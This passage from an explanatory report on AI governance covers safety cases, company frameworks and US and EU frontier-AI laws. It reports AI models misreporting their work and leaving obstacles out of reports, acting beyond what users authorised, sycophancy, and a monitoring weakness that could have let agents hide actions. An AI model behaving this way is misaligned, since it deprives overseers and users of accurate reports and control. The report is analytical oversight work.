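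1. At 3 bad replies per 100,000, 20 million health replies will include 600 bad ones.
2. One in 20 people who get this advice will follow it, which makes 30.
3. One in 30 of those will be seriously harmed, which makes one person a month.

A reviewer objects that the grader misses half of the bad replies and that one person in five would follow the advice. On those figures, there would be 1,200 bad replies, 240 people would stop their medicine and 8 would be seriously harmed. The decision depends largely on how many people follow a chatbot's advice, which no test of the model has measured. The other four standards would not have revealed that assumption.

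Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. For tests of dangerous capabilities, these include the assumptions that testers have thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the test task would also fail the real one, and that testers have brought out everything the model can do. They think development should stop if the justification is inadequate. In 2024 they thought developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator would have had grounds to stop much development.

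A company can easily slant a safety case, since it writes the argument and picks the evidence. It can leave out a doubtful step or bury it in a long document. Reviewers need time, expertise and access to the company's data, and their objections have little effect if nobody has to answer them.

### What companies have promised

After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised both a required process and a rule for withholding models. That May, it said it would explicitly approve each model's behaviour before launch, and would block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality. It would do this even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measure or testers' impressions. It also promised to list known limitations with each update, and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers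 would try a model early and give feedback. The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses what went wrong in April, but it is nearly impossible for outsiders to check because they don't know what the testers felt.

Many companies have adopted if-then commitments for severe risks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities, so it would not have stopped the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o.

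Under the framework, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge, described in the Carnegie Endowment primer, to pause deployment and development when its safeguards weren't ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up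 less safe.

Critics use this argument against developers. Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. In the motion, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the attorney general notes that the companies say they can't stop unless the government forces them to, and interprets this as a request to "tie them to the mast". Sean Heelan, quoted in the same post, objects to the idea that training must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He thinks that if a lab finds it hard to train models without interfering with other people's systems, that is the lab's problem.

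The companies' reasoning is strongest where a rival would create the same danger. If another chatbot already gives detailed help with weapons, withholding a similar one prevents less harm. The reasoning is much weaker for harm to a company's own users. Bad medical advice hurts them just as much if a rival's chatbot gives it too. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is. And if several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their standards.

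The condition can also favour caution. In thezvi's view, Anthropic had a clear lead in September 2026, and he suggested that it hold back its next top models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up.

OpenAI's framework may change. The company acknowledged in August 2026 that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

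### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but on 28 September it said it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes, the model sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later releases.

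Tests before release can therefore stop a launch because of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. In April 2025 OpenAI had let good scores outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. This time it cancelled a planned launch because the model behaved worse than its predecessor.

The decision may not prove much more than that. OpenAI had started releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so customers already had a strong model and the company lost less by waiting. It was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had just paused training of its most capable models. But OpenAI still had something to lose by waiting, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 the week before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal, saying the company wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users.

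Nobody outside OpenAI knows what standard it applied. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said there is always "a trade-off" in safety and alignment, which suggests that OpenAI made a judgement rather than applying a fixed limit. It later went ahead with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, although both left known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra in other ways. Without published limits, outsiders can't tell whether the later models met the same standard or a lower one.

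When a company withholds a model, no one can score the forecast behind that decision, because customers never used the model. A record of released models alone will therefore leave out some of the company's best decisions and any models it withheld needlessly.

### Safety cases for training runs

The day after it shelved the model, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. It described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out three parts:

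- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block progress.
- **Containment.** Teams should use partly trained models to attack the closed environments meant to hold them, so that they can find and close the gaps.
- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should alert someone on call and pause a run automatically before it does harm, and developers should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

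The guidelines cover only training, not use inside or outside the company. They call for written dissents and for approval by senior leaders, including the head of safety. thezvi would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that more people could say no. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but not a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

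By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It says its safety advisory group and a board committee "may" review and oversee the decisions, but does not commit either body to doing so for any particular decision.

Outsiders have begun to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and staff, as each assessment requires. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims of the kind that make up a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that tough tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning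 behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Altman had pledged the same access an employee has, and this arrangement gives less.

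Outside access has already been useful. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes. According to the same report, OpenAI resumed its paused training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not judge whether it had met its own conditions for restarting.

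### Publishing how well models follow their specs

Chan also proposes a standard for ordinary behaviour. For every behaviour in its model spec, a developer would publish a test result in the system card or explain why there isn't one. After release, the developer would regularly publish how well the model was following the spec in actual use. It would also collect reports of significant violations in one place, each describing the severity, investigation, repair and any change to prevent a repeat.

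If the invented company's spec told the chatbot not to advise people to stop their medicine, readers would see a rate of 3 per 100,000 before release and 7 after. They would then have most of what they need to score a forecast, though Chan doesn't ask for one. He does suggest that developers say which measurements they will track after release and which decisions, such as restoring an old model, might depend on them.

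He thinks developers should describe their procedures as well as their results. Even after the Grok incident, xAI's August 2025 risk policy described no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Hardware could in future confirm that a chatbot is running the published instructions, though this might reduce performance.

Chan acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to verify the results and that it isn't clear what a score of 95% or 98% would mean. A low score might reflect a behaviour that is hard to instil rather than a lack of effort. Developers could also easily look better by making the spec vaguer or dropping the parts their models break. A rule requiring publication would therefore have to make developers keep earlier versions public, so that readers could notice when an awkward promise was removed.

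### What the law requires

Laws written specifically for the most capable models mostly concern catastrophic risks. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Reporting and incidents | Thresholds, forecasts and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties in the EU AI Act | Developers report specs, tests and safeguards to the EU's AI Office, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Developers set risk thresholds and estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk |
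| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers set their own thresholds |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, but within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers set their own thresholds and send the state quarterly risk summaries |
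| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Adds independent audits of compliance |

None of the four sets a maximum misbehaviour rate. Only the EU Code requires developers to forecast anything, and the forecast is of when they will have a more dangerous model, not how often a released one will misbehave. The Code also requires developers to give the AI Office their model specs. Chan thinks developers may have to document how well their models follow the parts of the specs related to systemic risks, such as not manipulating people, but probably not the rest.

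The American laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that these large developers must implement the framework they publish and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to deploy. The duty to implement it makes its promises harder to ignore than voluntary ones, but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

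The quarterly summaries must cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). These thresholds determine which risks a company must assess, not how much harm it is allowed to cause. A chatbot that harms eight people a month through bad advice would probably fall outside the thresholds. The Act's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones are small for companies of the size it covers.

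A more demanding California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed safety and testing duties on large developers, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The outside audits in Illinois now come closest to an independent check. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* calls them safety compliance audits, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own framework without concluding that the framework was strict enough.

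OpenAI explains how it meets the California and EU requirements in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework covers models in public use and, in some cases, models used internally, if the risk is that they will get around oversight.

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), and the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

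The original version of the House's FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released a revised outline on 19 November that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, so it is unclear whether the Illinois audits would survive under a federal law.

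States are also using older laws. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. The claims include public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has found.

New York has passed a law that covers chatbots' everyday behaviour. From 1 June 2027, it will restrict emotionally manipulative or sycophantic replies to minors, according to The Paypers. To enforce it against a chatbot that sends millions of replies a day, the state will have to decide what counts as sycophantic, who grades the replies and whether a single sycophantic reply breaks the law.
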